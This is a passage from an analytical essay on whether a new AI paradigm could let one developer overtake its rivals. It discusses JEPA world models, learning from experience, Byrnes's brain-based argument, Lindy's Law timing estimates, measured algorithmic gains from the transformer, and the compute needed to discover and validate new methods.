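4. A third network, the predictor, tries to work out the second list from the first.
5. The program adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the error, and moves on to another clip.

If both encoders gave the same list for every clip, the predictor would always be right but would have learned nothing. Designers have to prevent this, for example by making the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first.

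To control a robot, developers also give the predictor a proposed action, and it predicts the summary of the scene that would follow. The robot's software tries many sequences of actions and carries out the one predicted to end closest to a picture of the goal. Transformer reports that a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 followed commands to move particular objects it had not seen before. For now, such planning works only for fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun hopes a similar system could plan in more abstract settings, the way a manager breaks "launch in a new market" into smaller and smaller steps.

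The evidence for JEPA is still limited. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May supported what JEPA tries to predict, but also found that current models are brittle.

LLMs may also understand more about cause and effect than LeCun allows. They have had to form complex internal representations to predict text well, and a model probably could not work out the rules of an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game without some grasp of what its moves do. World models can also be built with transformers. V-JEPA 2's encoder is a transformer, so JEPA differs from LLMs mostly in what the network learns to predict. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes another world model that is a transformer, and the company says its performance improves with more training compute. If world models are what present systems lack, developers who have spent years scaling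 transformers already know a good deal about how to build them.

### Learning from experience alone

Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, have a more radical objection to LLMs, which is that they start from human text at all. They want a system that learns by acting and observing what follows. The precedent for this is AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi, played against itself, and learned to prefer the moves that led to wins. It surpassed every human player without studying any human games.

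Byrnes agrees that LLMs get most of their ability from imitation. He cites research in which models rarely learned anything from RL that they couldn't already produce within a thousand attempts. Since 1,000 is about 2^10, RL added only about ten bits of information to what pretraining supplied. That research predates the mathematical results of autumn 2026, so it may understate what RL adds now.

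Board games suit this approach unusually well because their rules give the program a perfect simulator and a clear winner. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton himself holds a "big world hypothesis" that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. He therefore regards synthetic data as "a big mistake". If he is right, an agent cannot do most of its learning in fast simulation and has to learn at the speed of ordinary life. AlphaZero needed some 40 million games, so a system that learned only from real experience would have to be far more sample-efficient than anything built so far. This brings the problem back to the first of the four abilities.

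### What the new companies have shown

Some doubters don't name a particular missing piece. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the researchers who first showed what scaling could do, describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. Now, he says in a remark quoted by Transformer, it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He thinks new ideas are necessary, but he still expects large computers to be needed.

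Investors have put billions of dollars into companies that are looking for such ideas.

| Company | Approach | Public record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | world models of the JEPA type | $1.03 billion in funding, research papers, no announced product plans |
| Ineffable Intelligence (Silver) | learning from experience | $5 billion valuation, senior hires, a computing deal |
| Oak Lab (Sutton and Khurram Javed) | agents that never stop learning | aims and earlier research |
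| World Labs (Fei-Fei Li) | models of three-dimensional space | Atlas, which generates video and reconstructs real scenes |
| Odyssey | interactive world models | Odyssey-3, open to the public as a preview |

Odyssey has the most interesting result on learning from little data. It connects its world model to a small controller that turns predictions into commands. The business site Inc. Russia reports that a controller trained on about two hours of recordings from the game *GTA V* could also play *Red Dead Redemption 2* with no further training. Robot arms needed only a few dozen hours of demonstrations, and recovered from failed grasps although the demonstrations contained none. The company produced these results itself, and some of its figures need care. Its best score on a physics test, 66.1, came from choosing one of eight generated videos for each problem, and the average without selection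 was 63.4. Still, the pattern is similar to that of LLMs, which also learn new skills more easily after extensive general training.

AMI Labs is harder to judge. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, quotes one of its leaders as saying in September that it was in a "research and building phase", and attributes its caution about sharing details to fear of attracting rivals. Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026) reports that Ineffable Intelligence plans to build superintelligence with the methods DeepMind used for games. It will train on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in Google's cloud, according to Stanciuc's *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026), so it is not a small operation.

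None of these companies has publicly shown a system that competes with the leading LLMs across intellectual work. That is only mild evidence against them, since most are young and ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. There is more reason to doubt that any of them would be the only developer with its idea, since Google DeepMind also builds world models. In November a university institute in Abu Dhabi released a world model called PAN 2 with its weights and full training code (WAM, *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events*, 2026). Like JEPA, PAN 2 predicts changes in an internal summary, but it then turns the summary back into video so that people can compare the prediction with what really happens.

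### Byrnes's argument from the brain

Byrnes (2025) makes the most developed case for a single missing idea. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that LLMs lack.

1. Human intelligence comes mainly from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units and is more or less one uniform learning algorithm, which starts out random.
2. In any case, the design of the whole brain has to fit in a small genome.
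3. Little evolved between chimpanzees and humans, as Yudkowsky also argued. Yet this one design, without modification, went on to invent farming, science and rockets.
4. Nobody knows how the cortex works, and no existing AI algorithm can do everything it does.
5. So there is a fairly simple learning algorithm, able to reach general AI, that nobody has found.

The second premise is a fallback for readers who reject the first. Together, the premises make a good case that some better algorithm exists, because brains run one, but they don't show that LLMs will fail to reach general AI by a different route. Byrnes says he believes LLMs will fail but doesn't argue for it there. His argument therefore supports the second of the scenario's five conditions (that the missing piece is one idea or a few) better than it supports the first.

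The algorithm may also not be simple. The genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, so it could hold about 750 megabytes. Only part of that concerns the brain, but the essential code for a transformer and its training rule fits on a few pages. An algorithm could satisfy the second premise and still be thousands of times more complicated than anything in present AI, with many separate parts to discover. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* discusses the view of the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who suspects that much of the brain's efficiency comes from inborn reward signals such as curiosity, hunger and the wish for approval. If the cortex does roughly what a transformer does and the missing parts lie elsewhere, general AI might be an LLM with additions, and the companies that own the best LLMs would have a large head start.

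The comparison between humans and chimpanzees supports scaling about as well as it supports Byrnes's view. Gwern notes that scientists have looked for major novelties in the human brain without success, and that it increasingly seems to be a scaled-up primate brain. Byrnes can reply that primates already had the right algorithm, and that scaling up a different one would not guarantee the same result. That seems fair, but then the comparison no longer suggests that a small design change made the difference between chimpanzees and humans.

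AI research so far gives little reason to expect a vastly superior architecture. Several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM, have matched it without clearly beating it. Gwern observes that quite different architectures have scaling laws with similar exponents, and that learning rules proposed as more faithful to the brain do no better than the standard one and usually do worse. If some architecture were vastly superior, one might expect at least one of these attempts to have found part of the advantage. However, nearly all the rivals learn to predict text by the same kind of gradual adjustment, so they may share a limit of the overall approach. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against a better transformer that is easy to find, but much weaker evidence against a different kind of learning.

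### What the Riemann proof does to the analogy

Byrnes expected people to object that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. He answered that the Riemann hypothesis also remains unsolved, despite a million-dollar prize. He added that its proof might still be simple, since many proofs that took great effort to find are elegant in hindsight.

Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports part of the analogy, that an idea can stay out of reach for a very long time and then turn up suddenly. Mathematicians had strong incentives to find a proof for 167 years. A week before it arrived, forecasters still expected it in 2035, according to a comment by Yudkowsky in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports that in October the mathematician Terence Tao did not expect a proof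 before 2050 and thought it would need new kinds of AI and mathematics.

It is too early to say whether the proof is simple. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to reduce its 17 million lines of code to about 76,000, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein's account for human readers already ran to 265 pages and still had gaps. Byrnes doubts that LLMs can build new concepts on top of one another, and experts don't yet know whether the proof contains any. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says the proof seems to use "completely different ingredients" from an earlier, related proof, while his colleague James Maynard thinks it is too soon to tell how much is conceptually new.

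The way the proof came about fits Byrnes's view less well. He had predicted that LLMs would help find the next kind of AI only as other research tools do, such as PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. By Alpöge's account, Claude did more than such a tool does. He writes that he set up the approach, which combined two ideas in a simplified setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

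OpenAI had also announced a proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis in October, and another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had shared a long draft of his own attempt months before, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Masullo's draft is unfinished and has problems, but the company that reached a solution first still had at least one strong competitor close behind. The same could easily be true of a company that finds a new learning algorithm.

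LLMs may therefore find the next method themselves. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, argues in Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* that models will soon be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* cites an MIT study suggesting that AI models could write the weights of other networks directly, without human-style experiments. But AI research differs from mathematics, where a computer can check a proof line by line. Researchers have to train a new kind of network to find out whether it works, and small tests can mislead them, as they did with looped transformers.

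Byrnes is not sure that it matters who or what finds the new method, because he is concerned with the world that comes after. But the answer greatly affects whether one developer could overtake all others, because a search that depends on strong LLMs favours the leading laboratories, which would all be searching with similar tools.

### How soon a new idea might arrive

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even people who think AI needs a new paradigm should not assume that it is far away. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has.

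The rule follows from one assumption. Suppose that today falls at a random point between the last big advance and the next, so that the fraction u of the interval already behind us is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If t years have passed, the whole interval lasts t/u years. The remaining wait is longer than x years when t/u is greater than t + x, which happens when u is less than t/(t + x). So

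P(wait longer than x years) = t / (t + x)

The transformer dates from 2017, so t is 9. The chance of waiting more than 9 further years for the next advance of this size is 9/18, or one half, so the median wait is 9 years. The chance of waiting more than 3 years is 9/12, which leaves a one in four chance that the advance comes within 3. There is also a one in ten chance that it takes more than 81 years. For an advance as basic as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, and there is a one in four chance that it comes within a little over 5.

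The rule's estimate depends on which advance one starts from. Alexander's list of landmarks includes reasoning training in 2024, and starting there would give a median of only 2 years. Choosing a starting point requires knowing how fundamental the missing idea is, and the researchers disagree about that. The rule also assumes that there is a next advance to find and that nothing makes the present moment special. It does not address whether the next paradigm would be good enough for general AI.

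The rule also treats every year of research as equal, although there are far more AI researchers now than in 2017. If research effort grew by 30 percent a year and advances came in proportion to total effort, the median wait would fall from 9 years to about 2.5. Later ideas may be harder to find, which would lengthen the wait. Alexander thinks the two effects have roughly cancelled out in the past, but expects the growth in researchers, and later help from AI, to bring the next advance sooner than the rule predicts.

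Byrnes tends to say 5 to 25 years. Under the rule with t equal to 9, there is a 36 percent chance that the next advance comes in less than 5 years and a 26 percent chance that it takes more than 25. These numbers are too rough to plan by, but they are enough to reject the view that we can safely assume general AI is far off because it needs new ideas.

Alexander's account of how the change would happen is less favourable to a single developer. He thinks the laboratories already have many proposals for new paradigms but little reason to risk much on them while scaling works. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion in which all the laboratories would try their proposals, until one proposal let progress continue.

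## What single ideas have contributed to AI progress so far

How far ahead a developer could get by finding a new method depends on how much a single idea can improve AI. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this mainly from biology and economic history. Researchers have since measured it for language models by training old and new designs side by side. The transformer seems to account for most of the measured gain from better methods up to 2023, but much of its benefit appeared only as developers used more compute.

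### Hanson's case against large ideas

In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview by AI Impacts, Hanson mentions that the performance of the best locomotives has risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, with the biggest jumps making up a small part of the total improvement. In innovation generally, a big idea usually needs many small ones to make it work, so its benefits tend to arrive gradually. He expects progress in intelligence to be similar, because people, firms and nations get most of their capability from a large number of specific tools.

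In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Robin Hanson reports that older researchers told him a new AI architecture is almost always a rearrangement of earlier ones. He adds that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. He also cites Doug Lenat, who built Eurisko, the AI program whose architecture Yudkowsky most respected. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, and went on to build Cyc, a huge collection of facts entered by hand.

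Hanson later proposed a test on his blog, Overcoming Bias. If machine learning advances in unusually large lumps, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share of the citations. Dividing each paper's citation count by the average for its field and year gives a distribution with the same shape in most fields. Hanson expected the distribution for machine learning to be similar.

Citation counts are a weak test of how much a single paper contributed. Researchers may cite the leading paper of a year heavily whether it was slightly or vastly better than the next one, in which case citations would show which paper was better but not by how much. Hanson considered this possibility and thought it unlikely. But citations also have a ceiling, since a paper can't be cited by more papers than are written after it, however valuable it is.

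A reader of the same post raised a different objection, that small steps can end in a sudden result. The first nuclear bomb took many improvements. None of them alone increased the size of the largest possible nuclear explosion, but together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons of TNT. The objection applies only to technologies that don't work until every part is in place, such as Hanson's own example of brain emulation. Language models have so far improved more gradually.

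### AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go, was a counterexample. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves and another to evaluate positions, and they learned partly from expert games. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes the new version as having a single network and using no human examples. It ran on four of Google's specialised chips, reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself, and became the strongest version yet.

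In Hanson's view, accumulated knowledge should protect established competitors from a newcomer with a better design. Here the newcomer discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better without it. In about two years, Go programs had also gone from never seriously threatening a professional to playing far better than any human, although no AI was improving itself. Yudkowsky admitted he would not have predicted such speed.

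Hanson replied that one big advance should hardly change estimates of how large advances usually are, just as one big earthquake hardly changes such estimates for earthquakes. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also saw AlphaGo Zero as one more simple tool, like sorting or linear regression, that beats people at particular tasks. Computer science has produced many such tools without coming close to general ability.

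Hanson's reply is reasonable for a program that plays one game, but Cyc is a worse case for him. In 2011 he conceded that Cyc still did not learn fast, and suggested that it had too little content or the wrong kind. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of the two men's predictions, concludes that Yudkowsky was obviously right to dismiss Cyc, since modern AI systems do not need its knowledge. This is evidence against entering knowledge by hand, but not against Hanson's broader claim that capable systems need a lot of knowledge.

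The obvious candidate for a second big advance is the transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017, the same year as AlphaGo Zero. Unlike AlphaGo Zero's design, it proved useful in most areas of AI.

### What the transformer changed

Before 2017, many of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps its memory in a fixed-length list of numbers. At each token it erases part of the memory and adds something new, so information from the start of a page has to survive hundreds of updates to be useful at the end. Training is also slow, because the computer can't process the tenth token until it has finished the ninth.

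A transformer has no such running memory. Each of its layers computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The query represents what information would be useful at that position, the key represents what kind of information the token provides, and the value is the information itself.

1. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, by multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results. This gives one score for each key.
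2. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
3. It adds up the values in proportion to those weights.
4. It passes the result through a small ordinary network and on to the next layer.

For token i, with query q, keys k, values v and lists of length d, the first three steps are

w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

output_i = Σ_j w_ij × v_j

In the sentence "She put the letter in the drawer and locked it", a well-trained network can give "drawer" a large weight when it processes "it". The information travels in one step, even if the words are several pages apart. During training the whole text is available, so the computer can do these calculations for all positions at once, which graphics chips are very good at. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

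Researchers had already added this mechanism, called attention, to translation systems that read text in sequence. Vaswani and colleagues removed the sequential part and built the network from attention, ordinary layers and other existing components. So the transformer fits the remark that new architectures rearrange old ones. Researchers can separately measure how much the rearrangement helped.

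### The compute-equivalent gain

The usual measure of an idea's contribution is its compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats this gain as a function of compute, f(C), because it can differ from one scale to another. If the old method needs compute C to reach some result, the new method needs only C/f(C). When f(C) is 10, the new method needs a tenth of the compute.

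How f changes with C follows from the scaling laws of the two methods. Suppose the loss above the floor is A × C^(−a) for the old method and B × C^(−b) for the new one. The new method with compute C/f must match the old one with compute C, so

A × C^(−a) = B × (C/f)^(−b)

Solving for f gives

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, the exponent of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, the gain grows with compute, which makes the new method a scale-dependent improvement. Such a method can be worse than the old one at small scale and still be much better at large scale.

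Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers, so f grows in proportion to C^0.28. Both exponents are lower than the 0.15 from Hoffmann and colleagues, who used different text and tokenized it differently. When the loss was 2.5 above the floor, the transformer had a 29-fold advantage. Suppose a developer wants to halve that gap to 1.25.

- With an LSTM, this takes 2^(1/0.067), or about 31,000, times more compute.
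- With a transformer, it takes 2^(1/0.093), or about 1,700, times more.

The LSTM's requirement grows by a factor 18 times as large as the transformer's, so the transformer's advantage rises from 29-fold to about 520-fold, even though neither design has changed.

### A 22,000-fold gain in eleven years

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known estimate of the total gain from better methods. They collected results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of text prediction, then fitted a scaling law in which the effective size of the network and of its training data grow by a fixed factor each year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. Over the whole period the gain was about 22,000-fold, although growth in compute contributed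 even more to overall progress.

Ho and colleagues built a steady rate into their main equation, so the halving every eight months is not in itself evidence of the steady flow of small improvements that Hanson would expect. They also tried versions in which the exponents could change, and these fitted the data almost as well.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, shows how a single idea could produce the same trend. Suppose the advantage of transformers over LSTMs is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. If developers adopted the transformer in 2018 and then only scaled it up, a study of this kind could still record a further tenfold improvement in algorithms by 2025.

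A commenter on his article doubts that the 2024 study makes this error, because it includes models of different sizes at each date and could in principle separate the effect of time from that of compute. But the commenter grants that time and compute are so closely correlated that the results are very noisy. An experiment can avoid this problem by training the old and new designs from scratch.

### Taking the gain apart

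Gundlach and colleagues first took a small transformer of 3.6 million weights, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Most of the differences were small. The largest, 1.87-fold, came from changing where each layer rescales the network's internal numbers to keep them within a stable range. Returning to an older rule for adjusting the weights increased the compute needed 1.67-fold, and an older way of representing word order increased it 1.44-fold. Changing the schedule that sets the size of the weight adjustments made less than 5 percent difference.

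These gains also overlapped. When the researchers reverted four of the components together, the network needed only 1.33 times as much compute, although the separate results multiplied to 3.55. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably do worse than in a Model T. When components suit one another, replacing just one loses more. Multiplying the separate benefits of many small ideas will therefore overestimate their total. In all, the components they tested added up to less than a tenfold gain.

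For the second part, they trained modern transformers, "retro" transformers with the four older components, and LSTMs, each at a range of sizes. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million weights, and the LSTMs had up to 20.5 million. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTMs, 0.089 for the retro transformers and 0.093 for the modern ones. Nearly all of the change in slope therefore came from the original transformer rather than from later refinements.

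At 2017 compute levels, moving from LSTMs to transformers increased compute efficiency about 77-fold. The gain rises to 352-fold when extrapolated to a typical large budget of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. This second figure assumes developers still followed the 2020 advice of Kaplan and colleagues, which put too much compute into larger networks and too little into more text. Switching to the balance Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022 increased efficiency another 3.7-fold at that scale.

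Because the gains multiply, the fairest way to divide the credit is to count doublings.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance between network size and text | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 16% |
| Smaller changes | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 11.7 | 100% |

Of the 1.4 doublings from smaller changes, one comes from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. The researchers took that figure from other studies. Their total gain is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and small ideas they did not test could contribute to the difference. Even measured against the full 22,000-fold gain, the transformer's 352-fold gain would account for 59 percent of the doublings.

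### How far to trust the extrapolation

The 2023 figures depend on extending the measured lines far beyond the data. The largest LSTM runs used roughly 10^17 FLOP, and the 2023 budget is about 100,000 times larger. In a newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, calls this kind of extension "heroically extrapolating", since the slope might change at larger scales.

Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total gain with the difference between the two exponents set 25 percent smaller or larger than they measured. When they kept the curve fixed at the measured loss for 10^16 FLOP, the gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they changed the slope without fixing the curve to any measurement, the gain ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The second range is less informative because some of the curves behind it contradict the experiment's results. In both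 tests, the transformer and the better balance together still made up most of the gain.

The experiment's LSTMs may also have been weaker than necessary. Researchers have spent years tuning large transformers and have done very little of this for LSTMs, so better settings could narrow the gap. The experiment also left out later variants such as xLSTM, which has roughly matched the transformer. On the other hand, every network trained on stretches of only 128 tokens, which would hide some of the transformer's advantage if much of its strength comes from connecting directly to distant words.

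The 77-fold figure for 2017 is easier to believe because it requires much less extrapolation and other work gives similar numbers. Ho and colleagues had attributed a 60-fold gain to the transformer, and Sanderson and colleagues estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain at around 10^19 FLOP. So when the transformer appeared, using it was probably equivalent to having several dozen times as much compute. How much that advantage had grown by 2023 is much less certain.

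### Data against model design

A newer experiment seems at first to contradict this. In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han reported in an article for the Dwarkesh Podcast that better data had contributed far more to pretraining than better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained networks using different combinations of recipe and text, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

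At 10^19 FLOP, improvements in data between 2019 and 2025 were equivalent to a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and improvements in model recipes to a 3.7-fold increase. The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web and used much better filters, including a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

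The two results are consistent because Patel and Han's experiment leaves out the two largest ideas in the table above. Its 2019 recipe is that of GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain from adopting that architecture. It also doesn't measure the gain from better balancing network size against the amount of text, because Patel and Han looked for the best balance for every combination they trained. It measures only later refinements, which Gundlach and colleagues also found to be modest.

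The experiments also used different measures of improvement. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a fixed kind of text and trained all their networks on the same data, so their results exclude gains from better data. Patel and Han measured test scores, which cleaner and more educational text can raise considerably. Both could be right that no change in architecture since 2017 has come close to the transformer in value.

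Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Much of it made larger training runs possible, by keeping training stable or fitting larger networks into memory, and this would hardly show in a comparison of small runs. Careful filtering may also matter less for large networks, which have room to learn from text of mixed quality. The experiment leaves out RL, synthetic data and text written by paid experts. Patel and Han also did only limited tuning. One newer collection of text, the Pile, did much worse than the 2019 one, perhaps because the tests were a poor fit for it.

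They describe improvements in recipes and data as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88 percent of the variation in scores. If the compute savings were independent too, combining the 2025 recipe with the 2025 data should reduce the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 × 3.7, or 44. But the combined improvement they report is 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years, so the savings from better data and better models seem to overlap partly.

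### Ideas since the transformer

Byrnes reads this record as one very important idea, one belated correction to how developers scaled it, and not much else. He guesses that, apart from the transformer and its proper tuning, better learning algorithms have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He counts better data, longer context windows and RL separately. Byrnes checks his guess against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. He suggests that this drop in cost might break down into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from software tuned to the hardware, and 8-fold from better data.

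Byrnes calls his breakdown a guess. One commenter objected that the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use more than a dozen techniques that Gundlach and colleagues never tested, and that one of them, a new rule for adjusting the weights, gives about a twofold gain by itself. A member of Gundlach's team replied that their study stops in the first half of 2023 and so does not cover these later techniques. Byrnes then raised his estimate from 3–5-fold to 10-fold.

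Amodei describes a much faster flow of ideas. In a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes, he writes that every leading AI company regularly finds ways to get the same result with less compute. Many of these reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2, some by about 2, and "every once in a while" one reduces it by about 10. He estimated the combined gain at roughly fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that some of this progress is counted twice. If a company buys more chips, for example, its engineers may have to rewrite software to keep all the chips as busy as before, and that work could be counted both as more compute and as a better algorithm.

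Amodei has trained leading models and Byrnes, by his own account, has never trained one, so I would not dismiss the higher figure. But that figure doesn't clearly support the scenario. If every leading company occasionally finds a tenfold improvement, then companies have already found several ideas of that size without any of them getting far ahead of the rest.

Ho, writing for Epoch AI, takes a position between these views. He points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs, though they were released almost six years apart. Yet his best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, which would imply a drop of about a million-fold over that period. He thinks better data and a few scale-dependent ideas explain much of this drop, but is not sure they explain all of it. Epoch AI also lists an estimate that early reasoning models gave roughly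 a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. Reasoning training is therefore the clearest example of a large single idea since the transformer, although it makes models more expensive to run.

### How sudden a large idea can be

A large idea need not cause a sudden jump in progress. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, the research group AI Impacts looked for jumps across the history of technology and measured each by how many years the same gain would have taken at the previous rate. If a record had been rising by 1 percent a year and then suddenly rose 2.7-fold, the jump would equal about 100 years of progress. AI Impacts calls jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and jumps of more than 100 years large.

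*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends in 21 case studies. It found jumps equal to at least ten years of progress in 20 of the trends, and large jumps in 15. In total, 63 events produced 88 jumps, 39 of them large. But many of the earlier trends were too unclear to tell how much progress to expect. Only ten events produced a large jump that clearly broke with the past trend, and another five produced a clear jump of moderate size.

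We can't infer from these counts how common jumps are, because the researchers chose cases in which they already suspected one. The counts do show that jumps happen and are sometimes enormous. AI Impacts (2015) estimates that argon flashes, a very bright artificial light, represented about 1,000 years of progress in light intensity. Some of the other jumps are weak evidence about the role of ideas. The Pyramid of Djoser, one of the ten clearest cases, must have depended on labour and stone at least as much as on a new insight.

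The transformer's 77-fold gain in 2017 equals 6.3 doublings, or about four years of progress at eight months per doubling, so by this measure it was not a jump. The comparison is slightly unfair because the transformer itself helped make that trend so fast. If the trend had come only from small changes, totaling a tenfold gain over eleven years, the same 77-fold gain would equal about 21 years of progress and count as a moderate jump.

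Even four years is a long time in this scenario, though. The best open Chinese models are only months behind the leading public ones, so an idea too small to count as a jump in the history of technology could still put one AI developer far ahead. A developer with a large budget would gain most from an idea whose value grows with compute. Google had such a budget in 2017, but it published the transformer, so its rivals could use it too.

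## How much computing power a new method would need

A developer that wants to overtake its rivals with a new idea needs compute to find the idea, to show that it works at full scale, and to run enough copies of the finished system to make use of it. These tasks require very different amounts of compute. An outsider may have enough to find the idea but not enough to run the copies.

### Finding the idea

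In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining improvements used in two strong open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute behind the experiments reported in the original paper. The experiments in the transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight graphics chips.

Anyone could now repeat the transformer paper's experiments on rented Nvidia H100 chips for under $40 using 8-bit arithmetic, or about twice that using 16-bit. This estimate assumes that training software achieves 40 percent of the chip's theoretical speed, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Each chip would then perform about 2.85 × 10^18 operations an hour. The rental price is the mid-October figure from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures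 Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

The transformer took far less compute to develop than many of the other innovations on the list. Even so, Barnett finds that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. They could also have developed about half using no more than eight H100s. Nine of the 36 used almost no compute, often because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers can check without training a whole model.

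These figures leave out reinforcement learning, unpublished work from closed laboratories, and failed experiments, which may have used far more compute than the successful ones. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the requirement grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical one will need about 10^24 FLOP in 2028, which would cost about $1 million at October's price. The new companies with billions in funding could easily afford that, but few university groups could.

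The large laboratories behave as if experiments need a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, and other laboratories show the same pattern. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that more compute lets researchers test more ideas.

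Heavy spending on experiments doesn't prove that compute limits discovery, though. Half of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 870,000 H100s. That is enough to repeat the transformer paper's experiments about 60,000 times an hour, which is more tests than any research staff has ideas for. The same compute would allow about 60 experiments a day at 10^24 FLOP, but only about one every day and a half at 10^26. A large laboratory can therefore run almost as many small tests as it wants, but very few near full size. How much compute limits the search depends on how large a test has to be to show that a good idea is promising.

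### Proving it at scale

Small tests can understate the advantage a method has at larger scale. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer was only about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at the easiest target they compared, far below its estimated advantage at 2023 budgets. Suppose a new method's advantage over the transformer grows at the same rate, in proportion to C^0.28, and the two methods are equally efficient at 10^19 FLOP.

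| Compute used by the old method | Rental cost | Efficiency of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP | 10 cents | needs 3.6 times as much compute |
| 10^19 FLOP | $10 | equal |
| 10^22 FLOP | $10,000 | 7 times as efficient |
| 10^26 FLOP | $100 million | 90 times as efficient |

A researcher who ran only the cheapest test would drop this method, but training it at several sizes and comparing the slopes could reveal its promise for perhaps a few tens of thousands of dollars. That would not be proof, since the slope might change at larger sizes, but it could persuade an investor to pay for a larger run. Barnett notes that checking an innovation at scale often takes much more compute than the original experiments, and that only some of the papers included such a check.

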